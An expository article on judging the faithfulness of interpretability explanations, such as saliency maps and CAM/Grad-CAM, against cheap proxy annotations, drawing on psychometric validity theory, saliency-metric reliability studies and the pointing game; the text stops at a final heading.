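# Cheap annotations as the test of whether an interpretability result is faithful

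## Faithful explanations and the labels used to check them

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as rules. Researchers therefore produce explanations, such as a picture showing which parts of a photograph affected a classifier's output or a description of what an internal component responds to.

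An explanation can be wrong, for example by highlighting a dog's face when the network relied on the grass. Finding out what the network used requires experiments on it, which take effort and have no standard form. Datasets already come with labels that people made for other purposes, such as boxes around objects or clicks on birds' beaks, so researchers often score explanations against those labels. A label used this way is a proxy annotation. It stands in for a reference measurement, which is a more direct and more laborious test of what the model relies on.

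### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output, and plausibility is how closely it matches what a person would expect or find convincing.

An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a second network on explanations that people have written, then has it produce a sentence for each decision of the original model. The sentences will sound right because the network was trained to produce explanations like those people write, but nothing ties them to the original model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation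 marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights indicate a correct answer, yet every highlight is false as an account of the model. Convincing but unfaithful explanations are dangerous in some uses. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes such an explanation for the model's reasoning, may be worse off than with no explanation.

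Jacovi and Goldberg advise that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation's quality nor human-provided gold labels. Such labels reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do, and researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Taken literally, this advice rules out every benchmark built on boxes or keypoints. That may be too strict, because a human label can track faithfulness quite well if the model uses what people expect it to use, and researchers can check whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. A cheap label can then be useful without certifying any explanation as faithful, as long as it ranks the better method above the worse one.

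### Saliency maps, CAM and Grad-CAM

The most common explanation for image models is the saliency map, an image-shaped array that scores each location by its supposed importance to the model's output. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the photograph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that assigning these scores has no unique solution, because an input with *d* features needs *d* scores but the model gives only one prediction to derive them from. Every method therefore has to add its own assumptions.

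Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, exploits a particular network design. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds many units, and each unit outputs a small grid of numbers showing where in the image some visual pattern occurs. The network averages each grid down to one number and computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of those numbers. CAM keeps the weights and skips the averaging:

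$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at grid location $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that unit for class $c$. Summing $M_c$ over all locations gives the class score, apart from a constant factor, so each value is that location's share of the score. Enlarging the grid, typically 14 by 14, to the size of the photograph gives the map. The shares are exact only at the last layer. A single grid cell there can depend on a wide area of the original image, so the pixels under a cell with a high value are not necessarily the ones that produced it.

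CAM works only on networks where the averaging step comes directly before the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. For each value in a unit's grid, it calculates how much the class score would change if that value changed slightly, then averages the results over the grid to get the unit's weight. It forms the same weighted sum as CAM and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only evidence in favour of the class. On networks where CAM works, the two methods give the same weights, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM.

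### What a reference measurement involves

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the evidence it highlights and see whether the output changes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with twenty object classes. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. For one horse photograph, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting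 the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse", which leaves little doubt that it was using the tag.

A more systematic version is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record the drop in the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps made this way as their reference for faithfulness. They tested separately how well Grad-CAM finds objects, and counted those results as evidence of interpretability. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was low for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM.

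Wang and colleagues note that deleting part of an image also introduces noise, so the model's score may fall because that part mattered or only because the image now looks strange. One remedy, a procedure called ROAR, retrains the model on images with the supposedly important features removed. However, retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one being explained. Researchers can also replace an activation inside the network with a value recorded on another input and check whether the output changes to match.

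These direct tests sometimes disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One criterion, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's score after deleting the highlighted features, and should be large. Another, sufficiency, is the drop after keeping only those features, and should be small. If a classifier accepts either a duck's bill or its feet, a map of the bill alone does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, since deleting the bill leaves the feet. Anyone who calls a cheap label a good substitute therefore has to say which direct test it replaces.

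### Kinds of label and what they cost

The usual proxy annotations for images, from cheapest to most expensive, are an image label (which classes are present), a keypoint (a single pixel marking a named part), a bounding box, a coarse region drawn over a part, and a full mask that labels every pixel. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) estimates annotation times for PASCAL VOC 2012, where an average photograph contains 1.5 of the twenty classes and 2.8 objects. Saying whether a class is present takes about a second. For the more detailed labels, an annotator spends 18.5 seconds ruling out absent classes and then marks the objects. *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (Bellver, Salvador and colleagues, 2019) extends these estimates to bounding boxes.

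| Annotation | Time to mark what is present | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Image label | 1 s per class | 20.0 |
| One click per object | 2.4 s for the first object of a class, 0.9 s for each further one | 23.3 |
| Bounding box | 7 s per object | 38.1 |
| Full mask | 79 s per object | 239.7 |

Neither group timed the marking of coarse part regions. The closest timed task was drawing a free-hand squiggle across an object, which took 34.9 seconds per image. For the clicks in the table, annotators could click anywhere on the object, which is easier than finding a named part.

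Bearman and colleagues measured the times for clicks and squiggles themselves and took the others from earlier work, and some of those depend heavily on the annotation tool. The 7-second box comes from *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), in which annotators click an object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. Drawing a box of equal quality in the traditional way took 34.5 seconds, which would put the box row at 115 seconds. Masks also take less time now. With a model proposing outlines, annotators for *Segment Anything* (2023) needed 14 seconds per mask, about twice the time for a box. In the data pipeline behind *SAM 3* (2025), models propose the masks, and people or other models accept or reject them. The old twelvefold gap between image label and mask therefore no longer holds. However, someone scoring explanations often needs no annotation time at all,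 because the labels came with the dataset.

Interpretability research often uses one dataset of this kind, CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each image has a bounding box, 15 part keypoints with a visibility label for each, and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Five crowd workers per image marked the parts, making about 884,000 judgements in all, and the published keypoint is the median of their clicks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one worker per image supplied the attributes, along with a certainty score from 1 to 4. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks are pretrained before they are used on CUB.

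### The train and the rails

Suppose that in some training set every train stands on visible rails and no other class has rails. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to detect the rails, so it labels even an empty track "train". A benchmark then compares two explanation methods, counting a hit when the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the box around the train. Method A highlights the rails in front of the locomotive, which is faithful to the classifier but counts as a miss. Method B outlines the train and keeps scoring hits, although it is wrong each time about what the classifier detects. Method B could even be a program that finds large objects without ever running the classifier.

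The table adds a second invented classifier, one that does recognise trains by the locomotive.

| | Hit: brightest point inside the box | Miss: brightest point outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | Model uses the locomotive; map highlights the locomotive | Model uses the rails; map highlights the rails |
| **Unfaithful map** | Model uses the rails; map outlines the train | Model uses the rails; map highlights the sky |

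The benchmark checks an explanation only against the labels. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model works in an unusual way, and the score counts both against the explanation. This is a problem because people want explanations largely to discover unusual models, and the score is unreliable for those models.

Real classifiers do behave like the invented one. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that a Fisher vector model treated rail tracks as evidence for "train", and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised trains by rails and boats by water. Bach and colleagues sensibly used the box to study the model rather than to test the heat maps. They first checked the maps by replacing regions with noise, in order of supposed importance, and confirming that the prediction fell faster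 than under a random order. They then divided the average relevance outside the box by the average inside. On this reading, a high ratio shows that the model relies on context, and it doesn't count against the map.

In weakly supervised segmentation, which outlines objects after training on image labels alone, highlighting the rails as part of a train is an error. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted the railroad pixels wrongly marked as train for each correctly marked train pixel. Their method cut this ratio from 0.11 with CAM to 0.02 and raised overlap with the train's true outline from 52.9 to 78.1 per cent. These results are progress for segmentation, but they don't show whether the new maps are more faithful, especially since the procedure also retrains the classifier, which may itself have stopped relying on rails.

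The choice of measure can also change how methods rank, as results from Selvaraju and colleagues suggest. CAM had a localisation error of 57.2 per cent when tested against object boxes on ImageNet, clearly better than the 70.9 per cent of c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities backwards through the network. But c-MWP agreed slightly more with occlusion maps, scoring 0.220 against CAM's 0.208. This is only weak evidence, because the tests used different photographs and CAM needs an altered network.

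### Three assumptions behind the score

Treating a hit rate as a measure of faithfulness assumes that the model uses what people expect it to use, that the label covers that region, and that the scoring rule treats all methods alike. These assumptions concern validity, which is whether the score measures what it is supposed to. Reliability does not establish validity, because a benchmark can produce the same wrong ranking on every run.

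The assumption about what the model uses fails in the case of the rails. Better labels can't fix this, because even a pixel-perfect mask of the train leaves out the rails, just as the box did.

Even when a model uses the part of an image that people expect, the label may mark that part inaccurately. Bach and colleagues point out that a box round a slim aeroplane climbing at an angle is mostly sky, so a map that highlights the sky can count as a hit. A keypoint has the opposite problem because it marks only one pixel of a beak that covers hundreds. Annotators also make mistakes. In the study by Bearman and colleagues, 7.2 per cent of single clicks landed on a pixel of the wrong class. And a class-level label, which is given to every image of a class, may name a part that is hidden in a particular image.

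The demand for equal treatment is the easiest to overlook, because it concerns the steps between heat map and score. Zhou and colleagues turned a heat map into a box by keeping the area above 20 per cent of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected piece. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15 per cent. A threshold that suits a map of smooth blobs may break a map of fine speckles into small pieces, however faithful the speckles are. On the ImageNet test set, CAM had a localisation error of 42.9 per cent, against 46.4 per cent for an earlier gradient method. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the rule for picking boxes, CAM's error fell to 37.1 per cent. This drop of 5.8 points was larger than the 3.5-point gap between the two methods.

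## How psychometrics tests whether a measure is valid

Psychologists have a similar problem because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly and have to infer them from questionnaires, puzzles or other people's ratings. Psychometrics is the study of such measurement, and since the 1950s its researchers have developed ways to check whether a score means what people take it to mean. The American professional standards for testing, as cited in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a benchmark's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. For example, the same box score can be good evidence that a method finds objects but poor evidence that it explains a classifier.

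### Constructs and the predictions around them

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, a measure that its users already accept as correct. For example, an employer can compare employees' scores on a hiring test with their later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test when no adequate criterion exists. They used the term "construct" for the attribute that test scores are assumed to reflect, such as anxiety proneness. The faithfulness of an interpretability result is also a construct.

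The criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard for the test. The same doubt applies when someone checks a box score against a single deletion test and assumes the deletion test is correct.

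Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a set of predictions instead. A theory of anxiety implies that anxiety-prone people will sweat under threat of failure, that their friends will find them tense, and that the trait has little to do with social class. These connections form what they called a nomological network, a system of laws linking constructs to one another and to observable things. Confidence in the test grows as its scores match the network's predictions, including predictions of no correlation.

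Suppose a benchmark scores heat maps by how much of their brightness falls inside the object's box. Its nomological network might contain three predictions. First, high-scoring methods should highlight regions whose removal lowers the classifier's output. Second, a method's score should not depend on the size of the objects. Third, a map that highlights what the classifier uses should score well even when that lies outside the box. The classifier that detects trains by their rails violates the third prediction, so researchers would have to stop interpreting the score as a measure of faithfulness or limit that interpretation to classifiers that use the object. Failures are not always this easy to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct itself.

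A proxy measure can also come to be trusted more than the criterion that first justified it. People originally trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust it over touch as they found that different observers read it alike and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. A proxy annotation could in principle come to be trusted over its criterion in the same way, but it would need comparable evidence, which psychologists themselves often don't collect. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers quantify construct validity with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

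### Agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned part of this programme into a procedure. It places reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Agreement between two annotators who draw boxes under the same instructions is therefore evidence of reliability, while agreement between a box score and a deletion test is evidence of validity.

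Such agreement is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant evidence, which means that scores for different traits should not agree too closely. A test score depends partly on the method as well as on the trait. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1937 study of laboratory animals, in which an obstruction box and an activity wheel each measured hunger and thirst. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box. The wheel scores apparently depended more on how the animals responded to the wheel than on whether they had been made hungry or thirsty.

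Exposing this requires at least two traits and two measurement methods. Suppose researchers score sixty explanation methods for faithfulness and for class sensitivity, meaning whether the map moves to the right place when someone asks about the cat in a photograph instead of the dog. They score both traits twice, once with boxes, using the share of brightness inside the correct box, and once with keypoints, using how close the brightest point comes to a correct keypoint. The correlations below are invented. The values in brackets are reliabilities, which are each score's correlation with the same score on a second set of photographs.

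| Invented correlations | Faithfulness, boxes | Class sensitivity, boxes | Faithfulness, keypoints | Class sensitivity, keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness, boxes** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Class sensitivity, boxes** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Faithfulness, keypoints** | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| **Class sensitivity, keypoints** | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.66 | (0.84) |

Campbell and Fiske would start with the two correlations between scores for the same property under different labels, 0.35 and 0.30. These are above zero, which is some convergent evidence, and slightly above the 0.25 and 0.22 between scores that share neither property nor label. But they are far below the 0.70 and 0.66 between scores for different properties under the same label. A method's score on one box test therefore predicts its score on the other box test better than it predicts its faithfulness score with keypoints.

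One explanation would be that broad, smooth maps score well with boxes and sharply peaked maps score well with keypoints, regardless of what they reveal about the model. Label errors could add to the effect, since a misplaced box affects both scores computed from it. A paper that reported only the box scores might present the 0.70 as two tests confirming each other, and the reliabilities, all above 0.8, would not reveal the problem.

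Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement for the matrix is that the pattern of correlations among traits stay the same from method to method, which is informative only with at least three traits. They recommended reading the matrix by eye and using it to decide what to improve. Later researchers fitted statistical models to separate the effects of trait and method, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to converge and that there is no agreement on the best specification.

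### Scores that are too narrow or too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides threats to a score's validity into two groups. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores also vary consistently with something other than the construct. Messick holds that every assessment has both to some degree.

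A benchmark that checks only the brightest point of a heat map under-represents faithfulness. If that point lies on a bird's beak that the classifier uses, the map gets full marks even if it leaves out the wing and the background, which the classifier also uses.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get lower scores than their knowledge deserves. Similarly, a faithful but speckled heat map can score too low when the benchmark applies a threshold and keeps only the largest connected piece. Irrelevant easiness occurs when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Similarly, photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a program that always highlights the centre will get many hits without using the model. Because this variance is consistent,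 a larger test set doesn't remove it and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, a preference for complete object outlines contaminates a faithfulness score but should raise a segmentation score.

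### Validity as an argument for a stated use

Psychologists had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind a particular test needed. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argues that the details of the interpretation should determine which evidence is needed. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, develops this into two steps, first stating the claims that an interpretation or use depends on and then evaluating them.

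Take the conclusion that a hospital should audit its X-ray classifier with method A because A beat method B on a box benchmark of animal photographs. It depends on at least four claims:

- The hit rule treats the two methods alike.
- The ranking would hold on other photographs of the same kind.
- Agreement with boxes tracks faithfulness for the classifiers in the benchmark.
- The better method on animal photographs is also better on X-rays.

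Adding ten thousand photographs supports only the second claim. Benchmark papers usually give the most evidence for that claim because confidence intervals are easy to compute, but most of the risk lies in the third and fourth. A researcher who only wants to choose a method for drawing boxes around animals doesn't need the third or fourth claim.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, distinguishes evidence that a score reflects a construct from evidence that people should act on the score, and argues that calling both "validity" has held the field back. Similarly, a hospital might reasonably reject a faithful interpretability method because it takes an hour per image, but that would not count against the benchmark that identified the method as faithful.

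Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made a more basic objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Networks of correlations and arguments about use may help show that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. If every classifier in a benchmark happens to recognise objects by the objects themselves, box scores may correlate almost perfectly with faithfulness. Kane's account would allow researchers to defend the benchmark for classifiers of that kind, but the causal account would first require them to show that differences in faithfulness produced the differences in score. The scores might depend only on overlap with the object, which happens to coincide with faithfulness in these classifiers.

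The causal account has the practical advantage of suggesting an experiment. Researchers can change what the model relies on while keeping the picture and the label the same, then check whether the scores of faithful and unfaithful explanations change as they should. A correlation across existing models can't separate faithfulness from overlap when the two always occur together.

### How reliable are the direct tests?

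*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied psychometric statistics to the evaluation of heat maps. It studied perturbation metrics, which change pixels and record what happens to the classifier's output, rather than boxes or keypoints. Researchers would use this kind of measurement as a reference for a cheap label.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. They then compared four saliency methods on all 10,000 test images. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance backwards through the layers, and SHAP divides the output among the pixels by a rule from game theory. They also included a trivial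 baseline, a Sobel edge detector, which marks the edges in the image without using the network.

Two of the metrics change pixels one after another and average the resulting drop in the class probability:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ changes, $L$ is the number of changes, and the angle brackets denote the mean over images. Changing the most relevant pixels first should produce a large drop, so a high value is good, while changing the least relevant first should produce a small one, so a low value is good. The third metric changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop with that pixel's relevance in the map. Its inventors call it "faithfulness", but "single-pixel correlation" avoids confusion with the construct. Tomsett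 and colleagues ran every metric with two replacements for a pixel, the dataset's average colour and a random colour.

In their analogy, the network is a person taking a battery of tests. Each saliency method is a test, the metric is the scoring rule, and each image is a rater who administers the whole battery. Inter-rater reliability is then the extent to which different images rank the methods in the same order. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

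$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are the same for every image and 0 when they are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives the results, with 100 changed pixels for the two sequential metrics.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without edge detector | Random colour, without edge detector |
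|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value comes near 0.65, and changing fewer pixels mostly lowered alpha further. Some of the agreement in the first two columns comes from the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods.

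A benchmark's overall ranking can be stable even when alpha is low. Averages over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals, even though the rankings differed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues also acknowledge that the analogy with human raters is imperfect. Raters judge the same performance, whereas each image produces its own set of maps, and one method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on ships. The low alphas are most worrying for someone deciding which map to trust for a particular image.

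The overall rankings also depended on the order in which pixels were changed and the colour that replaced them, and testing more images would not solve this. When the most relevant pixels were changed first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked highest with a random colour. When the least relevant pixels were changed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient × input ranked last, so the edge detector, which ignores the network, beat three methods designed to explain it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this happened because an edge map gives low relevance to large patches of uniform colour, such as sky, and painting over them removes little that the classifier needs.

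They also tested internal consistency, or whether metrics meant to measure faithfulness agree with one another. For each saliency method, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of metrics across the images. Lower scores are better on the metric that removes the least relevant pixels first, so it should correlate negatively with the others if they agree.

| Pair of metrics | Sign if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
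|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel and most relevant first | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel and least relevant first | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most and least relevant first | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most relevant first, random and average colour | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The single-pixel metric correlates with the others in the expected direction, but only weakly. The images on which SHAP looks best by one of the two sequential metrics tend to be those on which it looks worst by the other. This is likely because the classifier's confidence on some images falls quickly whichever pixels change, which raises the values of both metrics. Campbell and Fiske would call this method variance. It may also explain some of the correlation between different saliency methods under a single metric, which averaged as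 much as 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were changed first.

Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network and one dataset, and they recommend repeating the checks for each new model. Researchers have since audited the reliability of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into separate features. Passing such an audit is necessary for validity but not sufficient, since a metric that gave the same ranking on every image would have perfect inter-rater reliability even if it put the edge detector first.

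### When direct tests measure different things

Low agreement between metrics may mean that they measure one thing badly or that they measure different things well. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reading, and the example behind their proof that three criteria can reverse one another's rankings shows how this happens. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its predicted class on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation selects. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them deleted. Then:

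$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high. Infidelity, the third criterion, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. With these numbers in a vector $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is the average squared error in predicting how the score will move:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

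Low infidelity is good. In the worked example, an input has four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three explanations, using the two highest-valued features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Values given to the four features | Features selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
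|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins one comparison. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of every single-feature change, so its infidelity is zero. But the features interact, and features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Keeping just those two therefore loses 19 points, and deleting features 3 and 4 loses 19 for the same reason. The example has no measurement error, and adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

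Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because it doesn't specify which claim about the model must be accurate. A highlighted set of features may mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and the same set may not satisfy both. Choosing a reference measurement means choosing one of these claims, and that choice needs a reason based on how people will use the explanation. This also matters for the causal account of validity, because if faithfulness in general is not one definite attribute, it cannot cause a score, though a precisely specified version of it might.

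Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by a method that splits joint effects among factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either named one. This counts against the ranking if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors in their records, but the ranking is defensible if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal.

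### Testing metrics on explanations of known quality

Another way to evaluate a metric is to test it on pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same strategy for psychological tests. In their example, researchers checked that churchgoers scored differently from non-churchgoers on a scale of attitudes to the church. The scale was meant to measure attitudes rather than churchgoing, but if the two groups had scored the same, there would have been serious reason to doubt it.

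The diagnosticity of a faithfulness metric is the proportion of pairs of explanations in which it scores the more faithful one higher. Earlier work used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanations. This does not work for explanations in words, because random text is not an explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead edits one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, although the question and the answer are the same. This is close to the experiment that the causal account of validity requires.

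Seven metrics were tested on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four tasks (fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning). A metric no better than chance should score 0.50, and none scored above that on every task with both models. The most consistent metric rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It scored significantly above 0.50 in five of eight measurements. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how far the prediction shifts. On fact-checking it scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma, so validating it on one model would have misled anyone who used it on the other. Tests on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear improvement with size.

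Some of the worst results are partly due to the scoring formula. Two metrics with all-or-nothing outputs scored close to zero, but the formula counts ties as failures because the faithful explanation must score strictly higher. A yes-or-no metric that scored each explanation by coin flip would therefore reach 0.25, not 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava compared two versions of the dots metric, and for fact-checking on Qwen, the yes-or-no version scored 0.008 and the graded version scored 0.824.

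The known answers also need checking. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They tested whether each edit had worked by checking whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable for the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was in the fact-checking task, but in the analogy task it was less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals. The study's highest score, 0.939, comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

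Diagnosticity can show that a metric prefers false explanations, but it can't settle the choice Shanklin and colleagues describe, between measuring what an answer depends on and measuring what is enough to produce it. An explanation that cites the wrong capital should score lower either way, so two metrics could both pass the test and still rank differently two explanations that each describe part of what the model does.

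## The pointing game: one pixel scored against an object's outline

The metrics that Tomsett and colleagues studied run the network again after every change to an image. The pointing game takes much less computation because it needs only a saliency map and a label. It checks whether the brightest point of the map lies on the right object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game, and researchers were still reporting results from it in late 2026.

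### How the game works

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a map made for one class picks out that class in a crowded scene, for example whether the map for "elephant" leaves out the zebra standing next to it. The game has four steps:

1. Choose a class that the labels list as present in the image, such as "elephant", and ask the explanation method for a map of that class.
2. Find the point where the map has its highest value.
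3. Count a hit if the point lies on any annotated elephant or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.
4. For each class, divide the hits by the hits plus the misses, then average the results over all classes.

A map can score a hit on a photograph that the network misclassifies, because the class comes from the labels. The map also doesn't have to cover the whole object. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the game compares only the "spatial selectiveness" of maps. They thought it fairer than tests that turn a map into a box, because it needs so little processing. They still had to choose the network layer for their maps, which they did using held-out images, and they slightly blurred the maps of three methods, which raised those methods' scores a little.

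The 15-pixel margin was added because CAM's maps were only seven cells across on the shorter side. It matters most for small objects. For an object 40 pixels square, the accepted area is almost three times the object's own area. TorchRay, a Facebook software library that later papers use to run the game, still uses 15 pixels by default.

Averaging over classes can make scores too low in small tests. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) points out that TorchRay gives a score of zero to any class that doesn't occur in the test images. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, Grad-CAM scored 48.9 per cent on the first 100 images and 57.1 per cent on the first 1,000. Most of the difference came from the missing classes.

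### The 2016 scores and the centre of the image

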